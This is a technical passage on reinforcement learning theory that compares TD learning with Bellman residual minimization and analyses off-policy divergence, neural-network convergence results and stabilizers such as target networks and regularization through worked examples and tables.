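The guarantee is loose, however. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) found that the Bellman error is only weakly related to the distance from the true values, because errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel. If every estimate is too high by 10 and γ = 0.99, the targets are too high by 9.9 and the Bellman error is only 0.1. If the estimates are instead too high and too low by 10 in alternating states, the Bellman error is 19.9, which is 199 times as large, even though the value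 error is the same size. The value function with the smaller Bellman error can therefore be the less accurate one.

A second difficulty is that with finite data, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, as Fujimoto and colleagues show. Suppose a log contains a move from s to s′ but no move that starts in s′. The learner can assign s′ any value and adjust the value of s to match, and the residual over the log will be zero. TD has the same problem, because its errors on that log are also zero.

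### When minimizing the residual works better

Scherrer's simplest counterexample to TD has two states. The first leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself forever. The estimates are again w and 2w, and the data contain both states equally often. These data are off-policy, because a process following the policy would leave the first state once and never return. With rewards r₁ and r₂, the fixed point is

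w = (r₁ + 2r₂) / (5 − 6γ)

The denominator is zero at γ = 5/6, so no fixed point exists there except for special rewards, and close to that value the estimates grow without limit. The following estimates are for a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second:

| | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 4 and 5 | 9 and 10 |
| Closest representable function | 2.8 and 5.6 | 5.8 and 11.6 |
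| TD fixed point | 10 and 20 | −5 and −10 |
| Residual minimizer | 0.77 and 1.54 | 0.29 and 0.59 |

At γ = 0.9, the TD fixed point is negative even though no reward is negative. The residual minimizer is also far from the true values, but it is closer than the TD fixed point here. Scherrer reports that it does better than TD on this chain for every choice of rewards and discount factor.

Another of Scherrer's examples favours TD and generalizes the aliased version of A-split. Some states depend only on one another, and the features can represent their values exactly. Other states lead into this group, and the features can represent their values only roughly. TD gets the first group's values exactly right, while the residual method sacrifices some of that accuracy to reduce the errors in the second group. This can matter a great deal for decisions, because an agent chooses its next move using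 the values of the states it could move to.

To find out which pattern is more common, Scherrer generated random problems with 2 to 30 states. In each, the process either stayed where it was or moved one state along a chain, and the rewards, features and state weights were random. For every combination of state count and feature count, Scherrer tested 400 problems at each of four discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999. TD gave the better approximation in more than half of the problems in every setting. But the average ratio of TD's error to the residual method's error was above 1, because TD's occasional failures were large. Scherrer concludes that TD is usually slightly better but riskier.

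The random state weights make most of these problems off-policy, so the 1/√(1 − γ²) bound for TD does not apply to them. The comparison also used exact solutions, so the residual method did not need double samples. The simulations are therefore strong evidence that TD can fail badly off-policy, but weaker evidence for choosing the residual method when the data is only a log of single transitions. Scherrer also derived the tightest error bounds that do not depend on the rewards and tried to use them to predict the better method for each problem, but they were of little use unless there were almost as many features as states.

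### Off-policy fixed points can be arbitrarily bad

TD can fail like this even when the features match the problem almost perfectly. *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) gives an example with two states, each equally likely to come next regardless of the current state. The discount factor is 0.99 and the true values are 1 and 1.05. A single weight w produces the estimates w and 1.051w, so w = 1 gives an error of only 0.001 in one state and none in the other.

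With on-policy data, half from each state, the fixed point is w = 0.998. If 70% of the data come from the first state, it is 1.31, and at 71% it is 3.68. Slightly above 71%, the error goes to infinity.

Both states have the same average next estimate, 1.0255w, which discounting reduces to about 1.015w. In the first state, raising w by 1 raises the estimate by 1 and the target by 1.015, so the resulting change in the error pushes the weight further up. In the second state, the estimate rises by 1.051, more than the target, so the change in the error pushes the weight back down. The second effect is stronger with on-policy data. As the first state's share of the data increases, the effects move closer to balance, until at the critical share A is zero and the weight is undetermined. The residual minimizer has no such singularity and gives w = 0.98 when the first state's share is 71%.

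Kolter concludes that convergence is not a sufficient standard for judging an off-policy method. LSTD would reach this fixed point, as would gradient TD, a family of methods designed to converge off-policy, and both would assign a value of 3.68 to a state worth 1.

Kolter also shows how to recover a guarantee. The on-policy proof requires that averaging over next states never increases distances. It is enough to require this after projection, and only for representable functions:

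‖ΠPV‖ ≤ ‖V‖ for every representable V

The data distributions that satisfy this condition form a convex set that includes the stationary distribution. For any distribution in the set, TD's error is at most (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest possible error, where κ measures how far the data distribution is from the stationary one and equals 1 on-policy. Kolter's algorithm reweights the samples to the nearest distribution in the set before solving for the fixed point, and in simulations it improved substantially on ordinary off-policy TD. The guarantee is weak, since the factor is at least 199 when γ = 0.99, but it rules out the infinite errors.

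Part of the difficulty lies in the data rather than in TD. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, asked how close any method could come to Πv with unlimited off-policy data. They proved that LSTD's error is at most

√(1 + (γ ‖ΠP‖ / σ)²)

times the smallest possible. Here σ is the smallest singular value of A after rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1. If the learner sees states only through their features, no other method can improve on this factor by more than a constant in the regimes they analyse. The same holds if the data miss some states. If the learner can tell all the states apart and the data cover every one of them, a factor of 1 is attainable: the learner can estimate the transition probabilities, work out the true values and project them.

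σ is a practical check because one can estimate it from the training log. In Kolter's example, it is about 0.011 on-policy and 0.00007 when 71% of the data come from the first state. When σ is very close to zero, the fixed point may be unreliable, even if training converges to it smoothly. For a neural network, one can apply the check to the last layer with the earlier layers frozen, since the output is linear in the last layer's weights.

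### Minimizing the residual when the policy is not fixed

So far the policy has been fixed. In control, the learner looks for the best policy, usually by learning a function Q(s, a) that estimates the value of taking action a in state s. The target becomes the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. Lee and Yang noted in January 2026 that work on the Bellman residual had concentrated on fixed policies, and set out the basic theory for control with linear features.

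For a fixed policy, the squared residual is a convex quadratic function of the weights. The maximum over actions divides the weights into regions, one for each policy that picks the highest-valued actions. The objective is quadratic within each region, but it has kinks where regions meet and need not be convex overall. Lee and Yang prove that a suitable form of gradient descent still approaches stationary points, where no small change in the weights gives a first-order improvement. Under a regularity condition, these points solve a projected Bellman equation with an oblique projection, which extends Scherrer's result from fixed policies to control. There can be several such points, and some may be poor solutions.

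With a separate estimate for every state and action, the surface is still not convex, but its only stationary point is Q\*, the optimal Q-function, and descent converges to it. With features, a low objective value f bounds the largest error in any estimate:

max |Q − Q\*| ≤ √2/(1 − γ) · √f

A similar bound limits the loss from acting on the estimates. At γ = 0.99 the factor is about 141, so f must be very small for the bound to be informative.

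They also study a soft version that replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. This removes the points where the maximum isn't differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent works with a constant step size. Gradient descent converges exponentially fast when the estimates are separate, and the gradient shrinks to zero when they are computed from features.

These results assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities, so they don't solve the double-sampling problem. When transitions are sampled, the learner has to use the TD error as a proxy for the Bellman error, as *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) explains for the soft case. The variance of the targets then enters the objective again unless a further step removes it. Lee and Yang also acknowledge that with separate estimates their descent method is slower than value iteration, which replaces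 Q with its targets at each step. They argue that the residual is more reliable because, with features, the projected form of value iteration may not converge, while descent on the residual still leads to a stationary point.

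## Checking whether training converges to the fixed point

A fixed point can exist without training reaching it. In Scherrer's two-state chain from the previous section, the TD fixed point at γ = 0.9 is w = −5. LSTD solves for this weight directly. TD(0) does not find it, because every average update moves the weight further from −5 unless the weight starts exactly there.

### The average update and its eigenvalues

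For a linear value function, the average TD(0) update changes the weights by α(b − Aw). At the fixed point w\*, b = Aw\*, so the error changes by

w − w\* ← (I − αA)(w − w\*)

Along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − αλ. The absolute value of this factor is below 1 for small enough α if λ has a positive real part, but above 1 for every positive α if the real part is negative. With small steps, the average update converges from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of A have positive real parts. In Scherrer's chain, A is the number (5 − 6γ)/2. At γ = 0.9 it equals −0.2, so with α = 0.1 the error grows by 2% per step.

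As in the three-state cycle, an imaginary part in an eigenvalue of A makes the error rotate, so individual weights swing back and forth. The swings die out if the real part is positive and widen if it is negative. A step size α that is too large can also make them widen, even when every real part is positive. Reducing α distinguishes the two causes, because it stops the widening if the step size was too large but only slows it if a real part is negative.

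Actual training computes each update from a single transition, so the updates scatter around their average. To handle this noise, the usual theorems assume that the step sizes shrink. The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the weights can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. With a constant step size, the weights of a stable learner keep fluctuating near the fixed point.

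### The on-policy convergence theorem

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that linear TD converges with on-policy data. They assume a fixed policy, linearly independent features and shrinking step sizes as above. The data come from one endless trajectory through a process in which every state can be reached from every other, so training visits each state s in proportion to its stationary probability μ(s).

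The proof measures distance by the RMS difference under μ, written ‖·‖ as before. Its first step already appeared in the error bound for the fixed point: averaging over next states cannot make a list of values larger. In full,

‖PV‖² = Σ μ(s) (Σ P(s, s′) V(s′))² ≤ Σ μ(s) Σ P(s, s′) V(s′)² = Σ μ(s′) V(s′)² = ‖V‖²

The equality right after the inequality sign holds only because μ is the stationary distribution.

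As in that bound, it follows that ΠT, the Bellman operator followed by the projection, multiplies the distance between any two lists of values by at most γ. This makes ΠT a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, V\*. Each time a learner refits completely to its own targets, its distance from V\* shrinks by at least the same factor.

TD(0) only takes a small step toward each refit, so the proof needs one more argument. Let g(w) be the average update before multiplication by α, and let ⟨·,·⟩ be the inner product weighted by μ. Then

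(w − w\*)·g(w) = ⟨V − V\*, ΠTV − V⟩ ≤ −(1 − γ) ‖V − V\*‖²

To see why, write ΠTV − V as (ΠTV − V\*) − (V − V\*). The first part has length at most γ‖V − V\*‖, and the second contributes exactly −‖V − V\*‖². The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at the fixed point, so the average update always has a component toward w\*. Liu and Olshevsky's gradient splitting, described earlier, gives the exact size of this component. Every eigenvalue of A therefore has a positive real part. A general theorem on noisy iterations then shows that training with the actual updates, rather than their average, also converges with probability 1.

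### How the proof fails off-policy

If the data have some other distribution d, the successors of the sampled states need not be distributed like the sampled states. The equality in the first step then fails, and averaging over next states can increase distances. In a shorter version of their paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that for any distribution except the stationary one, there is a process and a set of features for which TD(0) diverges. Their construction uses zero rewards, a single feature and a next state that does not depend on the current one. Kolter's example in the previous section has nearly the same form, and A becomes negative when the first state's share of the data rises above 71%.

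The standard illustration has two states. The first always leads to the second, which ends the episode with probability ε and otherwise leads back to itself. The states' features are 1 and 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

Suppose the data contain both states equally often. With ε = 0 and w = 1, the estimates for the two states are 1 and 2, and the estimate for the next state is 2 in both cases. Averaging over next states therefore raises the mean square of the estimates from 2.5 to 4, and a discount factor near 1 doesn't shrink them enough to offset this increase.

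For general ε, let θ be the weight that produces the targets. The best new weight w makes the derivative of the frozen-target objective zero:

(w − 2γθ) + (4w − 4γ(1 − ε)θ) = 0, so w = θ · γ(6 − 4ε)/5

Repeated refitting converges to zero if this factor is below 1, which means γ < 5/(6 − 4ε). TD(0) with small steps has the same condition, because there is only one weight.

Asadi and colleagues explain the condition by comparing two forces. The optimization force is the coefficient of w, and measures how strongly the regression resists moving away from its current targets. The target force is the coefficient of θ, and measures how much the targets themselves move when the weight does. Training converges if the optimization force is larger. At γ = 0.99 the numbers are:

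| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First state: optimization and target force | 1 and 1.98 | 1 and 1.98 |
| Second state: optimization and target force | 4 and 3.56 | 4 and 2.77 |
| Both states together | 5 and 5.54 | 5 and 4.75 |
| Factor per refit | 1.109 | 0.950 |
| Weight after 50 refits, starting from 1 | 175 | 0.08 |
| Discount factors that converge | below 0.893 | all below 1 |

In both columns, updates in the first state push w away from the fixed point, because raising w by 1 raises that state's estimate by 1 but its target by 1.98. Updates in the second state push w back, and do so more strongly when episodes often end there. They outweigh the first state's updates at ε = 0.3 but not at ε = 0.1. The model can represent the true values in both cases, so this ability doesn't guarantee convergence.

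*Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of lecture slides with textbook extracts, traces repeated updates on the first transition alone, starting from w = 10 with a step size of 0.1 and γ close to 1. The second state's estimated value is about 10 higher than the first's, so the update raises w to about 11. This raises the second state's estimate to about 22 and the gap to about 11, so the next update raises w to about 12.1. With on-policy data, the learner would also have to update the second state after each visit to the first, which would bring w back down.

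Whether training converges therefore depends on how much of the data comes from each state. If ε = 0.1 and every episode starts in the first state, the process visits the second state ten times for each visit to the first. The first state's share is then 9%, and training at γ = 0.99 converges for shares up to 31%. Moving away from the on-policy shares can even help, as Asadi and colleagues point out. Refitting on the second state alone multiplies the weight by 0.891 each time, so the weight shrinks faster than with on-policy data, where the factor is 0.918.

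With several weights, the forces become matrices, M_w and M_θ, whose difference is A. Complete refits converge if and only if every eigenvalue of M_w⁻¹M_θ has magnitude less than 1. This condition can differ from the one for small TD steps, because a complete refit may overshoot a rotating error that small steps would damp.

Whether training converges also depends on details of the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) replaced the estimate w·x(s) with w·(x(s) + u), where the learner also adjusts u. Starting from u = 0, the estimates first grew as if diverging, then converged to zero.

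### Baird's star-shaped example

In Baird's example, training fails to converge even though the learner could represent any values, since it has eight weights for seven states and its feature lists are linearly independent. A lack of flexibility therefore can't explain the failure, as it might in the two-state example, where the learner has one weight for two states.

Six of the states form the points of a star, and the seventh is its centre. One action leads to a random point and the other to the centre. The policy that collects the data chooses the first action six times out of seven, so all states are equally common in the data. The policy under evaluation always moves to the centre. Rewards are zero and γ = 0.99. The value estimate is 2w_i + w₈ for point i and w₇ + 2w₈ for the centre.

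The shared weight w₈ causes the divergence. In the slides, all weights start at 1 except w₇, which starts at 10, so each point has an estimate of 3 and the centre has an estimate of 12. The points are six of the seven states, and their target is 0.99 × 12, so updates there raise w₈, which counts double in the centre's estimate. The centre is the seventh state, and its target is 0.99 times its own estimate, so updates there lower that estimate only slightly.

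For the average update, A has two negative eigenvalues, about −0.24 and −0.02. With a step size of 0.01, the faster-growing error increases tenfold in about a thousand steps. This calculation involves no sampling, so noise cannot be causing the growth. The learner also doesn't choose actions, and the model is linear.

The slides attribute the risk to combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, known as the deadly triad, and say that any two of the three are safe together. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem supports this for linear value functions, but their paper also gives an example in which on-policy training diverges with a nonlinear value function.

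### A nonlinear spiral with on-policy data

The example has three states in a cycle and no rewards. At each step, the process stays in its current state or moves to the next one, with equal probability. The value function has a single parameter θ. As θ increases, its estimates for the three states spiral slowly outward from zero, and they always add up to zero.

For estimates that add up to zero, averaging over next states halves their size and turns them by 60 degrees around the origin. The target is closer to the true values than the current estimates, but in a different direction from the origin. A learner with a separate estimate for each state would move toward the target at each step and spiral inward to zero. The one-parameter learner can move its estimates only along its curve. If that curve spirals outward in the same direction as the turn, the part of the update along the curve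 points outward, so both θ and the estimates grow without limit.

The on-policy proof fails here because it relies on projecting onto a flat set, such as a plane. On a curve, the update can remove the component that would reduce the error and keep the component that rotates it. In *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, Brandfonbrener and Bruna generalized the construction by showing how to build a value function for which TD diverges whenever the matrix D(I − γP) for an on-policy process has a non-real eigenvalue. In their simulations of the spiral, adding enough reverse moves made training converge, as Ollivier's result for reversible chains suggests. Training also converged with three-step targets, which include three rewards before using an estimate.

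Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their value function somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could diverge in the same way. Their example still shows that on-policy data alone does not guarantee convergence for every smooth model.

### What is known for neural networks

Convergence theorems for neural networks restrict the network, the environment or the training. One approach makes the network so wide that its weights hardly need to change. The network then behaves like a linear model with the features it had at initialization, so arguments about linear models apply. *Neural Temporal-Difference Learning Converges to Global Optima* (Cai et al., 2019) uses this approach. As Brandfonbrener and Bruna describe the result, it covers networks with one hidden layer, trains only that layer, and requires a regularity condition on the stationary distribution. Global convergence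 holds in the limit of infinite width. Such a network learns almost no new features, although learning features is usually the reason for using a neural network.

Brandfonbrener and Bruna allow the features to change. Their first result covers networks whose output scales by a power of c when all parameters are multiplied by c, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. (A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.) Such a network can always shrink its estimates by shrinking its parameters, which is impossible in the spiral example. They prove that, with on-policy data, the RMS size of the estimates keeps returning to at most the RMS reward divided by 1 − γ, or arbitrarily close to that bound. This rules out steady growth to infinity but not endless oscillation. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 times the RMS reward.

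Their second result shows that any smooth model converges to the true values if the environment is reversible enough to compensate for how much the model distorts the update. The distortion is the ratio of how easily the model's estimates change in the easiest direction to how easily they change in the hardest. This ratio is finite only if the model has at least as many parameters as there are states. Both results apply to average updates with infinitesimal steps.

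In October 2026, Settai and colleagues proved the first result in which a network both learns features and has parameters that converge. They study networks with one hidden layer in the mean-field limit, where the number of hidden units goes to infinity and training changes a probability distribution over the units' parameters. Training adds Gaussian noise of strength τ and a quadratic penalty of strength λ on the parameters.

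Their condition is ρτ > L_p, which again compares how fast training fits the targets with how much the targets move. The product ρτ is the rate at which noisy training settles if the targets are frozen. L_p measures how sensitive the frozen-target objective is to changes in the parameters that produce the targets. If the condition holds, there is a unique fixed point, and the distance to it shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−(ρτ − L_p)t). The proof does not require on-policy data, and a version of it covers soft Q-learning, which uses the smoothed maximum described earlier.

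The noise and the penalty also move the fixed point away from the true values. If some distribution q of parameters represents the true values exactly, and the data are on-policy, then

‖V − v‖² ≤ τ/(1 − γ) · KL(q ‖ g)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and g is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance τ/λ. A stronger penalty makes convergence easier to guarantee, but it also concentrates g near zero. This increases the KL term for solutions that need large parameters, which makes the bound looser.

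The condition may be demanding. One way to satisfy it, from Settai and colleagues, is to make λ larger than L_p plus the product of the largest possible TD error and the largest curvature of a hidden unit's output. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, true values can be as high as 100. The network's output in this model is an average over its units, so a unit must also be able to output 100. The bound on the TD error is then 200, and λ has to exceed 200 times that largest curvature. A weaker penalty might still be enough, since making λ this large is sufficient but not necessary.

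The bounded output also keeps the estimates in this model from growing without limit, regardless of the theorem. The theorem shows that training converges instead of wandering or cycling. It does not cover finite-width networks, finite step sizes or sampled transitions.

Settai and colleagues also trained finite networks on simplified versions of two Atari games, Asterix and Breakout, with fixed policies. On Asterix, the squared TD error of the unregularized network fell and later rose, and regularization prevented most of the rise. On Breakout, training was already stable. The added noise made little difference in either game. They did not estimate ρ or L_p, so the experiments do not test the condition. The rise on Asterix does not clearly show instability, because the squared TD error can increase while the estimates improve.

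### Signs of divergence in practice

As with σ in the previous section, one can estimate the eigenvalues of A from the training log, for a linear model or for a network's last layer. If any eigenvalue has a clearly negative real part, TD(0) will diverge on those data. If the real part is close to zero, sampling error may hide its sign. When the whole network is training, A changes along with the features, so practitioners mostly watch the value estimates instead.

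A simple check is whether value estimates exceed the largest value the rewards allow. If every reward is between −1 and 1, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − γ) in size, or 100 when γ = 0.99. Van Hasselt and colleagues called any larger estimate soft divergence. In 2018 they measured it in variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values with a neural network and replays stored transitions. They tested 336 settings on 57 Atari games, with three runs each.

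No run produced infinite or undefined values. But estimates often rose above a million and then usually fell back below 100, as in the two-state example with the extra parameter. A check at the end of training would miss such a temporary rise.

Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning. The rate depended on each part of the triad:

| Plain Q-learning | Share of runs with soft divergence |
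|---|---|
| Targets with one reward before the estimate | 94% |
| Targets with ten rewards before the estimate | 21% |
| Replay that samples transitions uniformly | 52% |
| Replay that strongly favours transitions with large errors | 77% |
| Small networks | 53% |
| Larger networks | 67% |

The results in the last two rows contradicted the expectation of van Hasselt and colleagues that a more flexible network would behave more like a table of separate estimates. Runs with soft divergence generally played worse. Some of these runs had estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

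Estimates can also be badly inflated without crossing the limit. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that starts with a rewarded action. Raising the estimate for that action in one state also raises it in the next state, because the network treats the two states as similar. The same action then has the highest estimate in the next state, so that estimate sets the target and raises the first estimate again. If the two estimates rise equally, replaying the transition repeatedly drives both to r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99 this is 100, even if the reward comes only once. In the two-state example, the next estimate rises twice as fast as the current one, and the same kind of loop makes the estimates grow without limit.

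Poor coverage of actions is another source of growth. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a more random policy more often requires value estimates for actions that are rare in the data. According to the paper, the errors in these estimates can compound, and the policy then learns to exploit them.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They ran soft actor-critic, a method that trains a policy together with a value network called the critic, on simulated walking robots. As a stress test, they used critics with 2,048 units per hidden layer and no normalization, and made several training updates per environment step. They stopped any run whose critic loss exceeded 10⁸ or whose average value estimate exceeded 10⁶ in absolute value.

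At four updates per step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on the Walker2d task and 11 of 32 on Ant within 80,000 steps. It stopped none of the 40 runs on three other tasks. The Walker2d runs differed only in random seed, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a setup is stable. Network and batch size also mattered. At sixteen updates per step on Walker2d, the guard stopped all ten runs with the large networks and batches, but none of the 24 runs with standard ones over a slightly longer period.

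Early growth in the estimates helped predict which runs the guard would stop sooner. Bu and colleagues measured how fast the logarithm of the average estimate rose between steps 5,000 and 15,000. When they compared pairs of runs, the guard stopped the one with faster growth first in 78% of cases on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. At step 15,000, the estimates in runs that the guard later stopped typically still had to grow more than a hundredfold to trigger it. The share of inactive units in the critic, which practitioners often monitor, was not a useful predictor.

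This growth differed from the constant-factor growth of the linear examples. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) approximated the deep Q-learning update with a linear one and examined whether that is a contraction. An unstable linear update would give a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The curves in the experiments by Bu and colleagues bent downward, and extending the early line on Walker2d predicted the stop about 32,000 steps too soon. The policies also changed during training, so the runs do not isolate the instability of learning values for a fixed policy.

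A run that the guard does not stop may still be unstable. Of the 33 such runs on Walker2d, 30 had estimates that were still rising at the end, and 18 ended with estimates at or above the lowest level at which the guard had stopped another run.

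## Choosing a stabilizer: target networks, regularization and gradient TD

When value estimates keep growing, a practitioner can use a target network to hold the targets constant for longer, regularization to penalize large weights, or gradient TD to replace the TD update with one that descends a loss. A remedy should be judged by whether it moves the fixed point as well as whether it makes training converge, since TD's fixed point can itself be bad.

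### How a target network works

A target network divides training into cycles. At the start of each cycle, the program copies the current weights w into the target weights θ. It then takes K gradient steps in w on the frozen-target objective H(θ, w). With K = 1 this is TD(0), and as K grows, each cycle approaches a complete refit to the targets. Deep Q-networks use this periodic copy. Many actor-critic methods instead use a soft update, which moves θ a small fraction of the way toward w after every step.

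A target network does not move the fixed point. If w already fits its own targets as well as possible, the gradient of H is zero when the cycle starts, so all K steps leave w unchanged. Conversely, with small steps, gradient descent on a linear regression ends where it began only if it began at the best fit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) concludes that target networks stabilize training but do not change the point it converges to. A target network therefore cannot correct the negative values at the fixed point of Scherrer's chain.

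### A one-weight example

Suppose the data contain a single transition, from a state with feature 1 to a state with feature −2. The reward is zero, γ = 0.99 and the step size is 0.1. The estimates are w and −2w, so the frozen target is −1.98θ. Each gradient step closes a tenth of the gap between w and this target. After K steps, a fraction 0.9^K of the gap remains, and the cycle as a whole has multiplied the weight by

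1 − 2.98(1 − 0.9^K)

If the next state has feature +2 instead, the target is 1.98θ and the factor is 1 + 0.98(1 − 0.9^K).

| Steps per cycle | Factor with next feature −2 | Factor with next feature +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD) | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 1.34 |
| 10 | −0.94 | 1.64 |
| 11 | −1.04 | 1.67 |
| Complete refit | −1.98 | 1.98 |

With feature −2, training converges for K up to 10 and diverges for K of 11 or more. At K = 4, each cycle brings the weight close to zero, and longer cycles overshoot by more and more. With feature +2, training diverges for every K, and freezing the target only slows the growth. Ten steps multiply the weight by 1.64 with K = 10 and by 2.55 under plain TD.

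In both cases, a cycle has the same effect as one TD step of size 1 − 0.9^K. With feature −2, A is 2.98, and TD converges for step sizes below 2/2.98, or about 0.67. Ten frozen steps are equivalent to a step of 0.65, which converges, and eleven to a step of 0.69, which diverges. With feature +2, A is −0.98, and no positive step size works. In any model with one weight, including the two-state example of the previous section, freezing the targets only changes the effective step size, as long as the gradient steps are small enough for the regression itself to converge. Freezing can make a convergent method diverge, but it can rescue TD only in models with at least two weights.

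### When freezing the targets helps

With several weights, a cycle also changes the direction of the update. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write a whole cycle as

w ← w + B_K (b − Aw), with B_K = α[ I + (I − αM_w) + … + (I − αM_w)^(K−1) ]

M_w is the average of x(s)x(s)ᵀ over the data. B_K is a preconditioner, a matrix that changes the path of an iterative method without changing the equation it solves. For TD, B_K is αI, which scales all directions equally. As K grows, B_K approaches the inverse of M_w, which corrects for how common and how correlated the features are. Training converges to a unique fixed point exactly when every eigenvalue of I − B_K A has magnitude below 1.

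TD and complete refitting thus solve the same equation, Aw = b, but either can converge where the other fails. In the example with feature −2, TD converges but complete refits do not. Wu and colleagues prove that if TD converges for small enough steps, then so does training with any given K, although the largest safe step size may shrink toward zero as K grows. They also prove that if A is invertible, complete refits converge exactly when, for every step size small enough for the regression to converge, training converges for all sufficiently large K.

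When TD diverges instead, the determinant of A gives a quick way to check whether freezing could help. With suitably small steps, B_K has a positive determinant. If A has a negative determinant, then B_K A does too, so it must have a negative real eigenvalue. The error along the corresponding eigenvector grows in every cycle, so no value of K can make training converge.

Baird's star-shaped example passes this test because its two negative eigenvalues have a positive product. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) trained on it with a step size of 0.01 and γ = 0.99 in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*. Training diverged at K = 1, 5 and 10, more slowly for the larger values, and converged at K = 500 and above. For the seven-state version described earlier, a calculation with the average update gives a threshold of about 80 steps.

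The reason is that Baird's learner has enough weights to reproduce any list of targets. A complete refit then replaces every estimate with its target, as it would in a table, and multiplies the largest error by at most γ. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a convergence condition for linear models with more parameters than distinct data points. Updates over all states and actions meet the condition, as does a batch of complete episodes. Neither the target network nor the extra parameters would provide this guarantee alone. In the paper's tests on Baird's example, combining the two led to faster convergence than residual minimization or gradient TD.

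The step size matters as much as K. In Baird's example with K = 500, reducing the step size from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the average update diverge again, because 500 of the smaller steps leave the regression too far from complete. Lowering the learning rate, usually a safe response to instability, can therefore undo the benefit of a target network unless we also increase K. The eigenvalue check from the previous section still works if we apply it to I − B_K A, with the actual K and α, instead of to A.

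### Convergence theorems for target networks

The first convergence proofs for target networks covered data on which TD already converges. In *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, Lee and He (2019) assume a fixed policy, linear features, independent on-policy samples and shrinking step sizes. They prove that TD with a soft target update converges to the usual projected Bellman solution with probability 1, as does a symmetric variant in which two sets of weights supply targets for each other. They also give a finite-sample bound for periodic copies. Asadi and colleagues point out that this bound only places the final weights near the fixed point, because the errors from incomplete fits add up. In Lee and He's simulations, the target-based methods were slower at first but ended with smaller errors and less variance.

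Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied off-policy data, for both fixed policies and Q-learning. Their algorithms add a penalty on the weights and use projections to keep them within a bounded region. They therefore converge to the fixed point of the penalized problem, and the theorem does not show that a target network alone would be enough for convergence.

Fellows and colleagues leave the periodic update as it is and allow neural networks. Their condition combines three numbers. F bounds the factor by which a complete refit multiplies the distance to the fixed point, and T does the same for a single TD step. The third number, q, is the fraction of the regression error that remains after one gradient step in the slowest direction. Training contracts toward the fixed point if

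q^(K−1) T + (1 + q^(K−1)) F < 1

With F = 0.85, T = 1.5 and q = 0.9, the condition holds for K ≥ 28, even though a TD step alone could increase the error by half. If F is 1 or more, no K satisfies the condition. With sampling noise, the weights come within some distance of the fixed point, and lowering α can reduce that distance.

This result requires a constant step size. If α shrinks toward zero while K stays the same, a cycle becomes equivalent to one TD step of size Kα, and the benefit of freezing disappears. Fellows and colleagues conclude that a target network cannot make an unstable TD method converge when step sizes shrink.

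In Q-learning, the maximum over actions makes the error follow a different matrix whenever the actions with the highest estimated values change. A theorem in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) bounds the error's growth rate over every possible sequence of these matrices. If the bound for complete refits is below 1, Q-learning converges to the exact projected solution for every sufficiently long target-update period K, without an added penalty or projection. Sufficiently slow soft updates also lead to this solution. Stability at both K = 1 and very large K does not guarantee stability at intermediate periods. The theorem covers average updates with a constant step size, and Lee outlines how to extend it to include sampling noise.

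### Regularization and its bias

Regularization usually adds the penalty ½η‖w‖² to the loss. For a linear model, the average update becomes α(b − (A + ηI)w), so each eigenvalue of A rises by η. TD with small steps then converges if η is larger than the magnitude of the most negative real part among A's eigenvalues. In Baird's example, any η above 0.24 is enough.

The penalty also moves the fixed point from A⁻¹b to (A + ηI)⁻¹b. In Baird's example the rewards are zero, so b is zero and the fixed point stays at zero for any η. The shift does occur in Scherrer's chain, where b is nonzero. At γ = 0.9, with a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, A = −0.2 and b = 1. The true values are 9 and 10.

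| Penalty η | Fixed point w | Estimates | RMS error | Does TD(0) converge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 and −10 | 17.3 | No |
| 0.25 | 20 | 20 and 40 | 22.6 | Yes |
| 0.37 | 5.9 | 5.9 and 11.8 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 and 2.5 | 7.6 | Yes |

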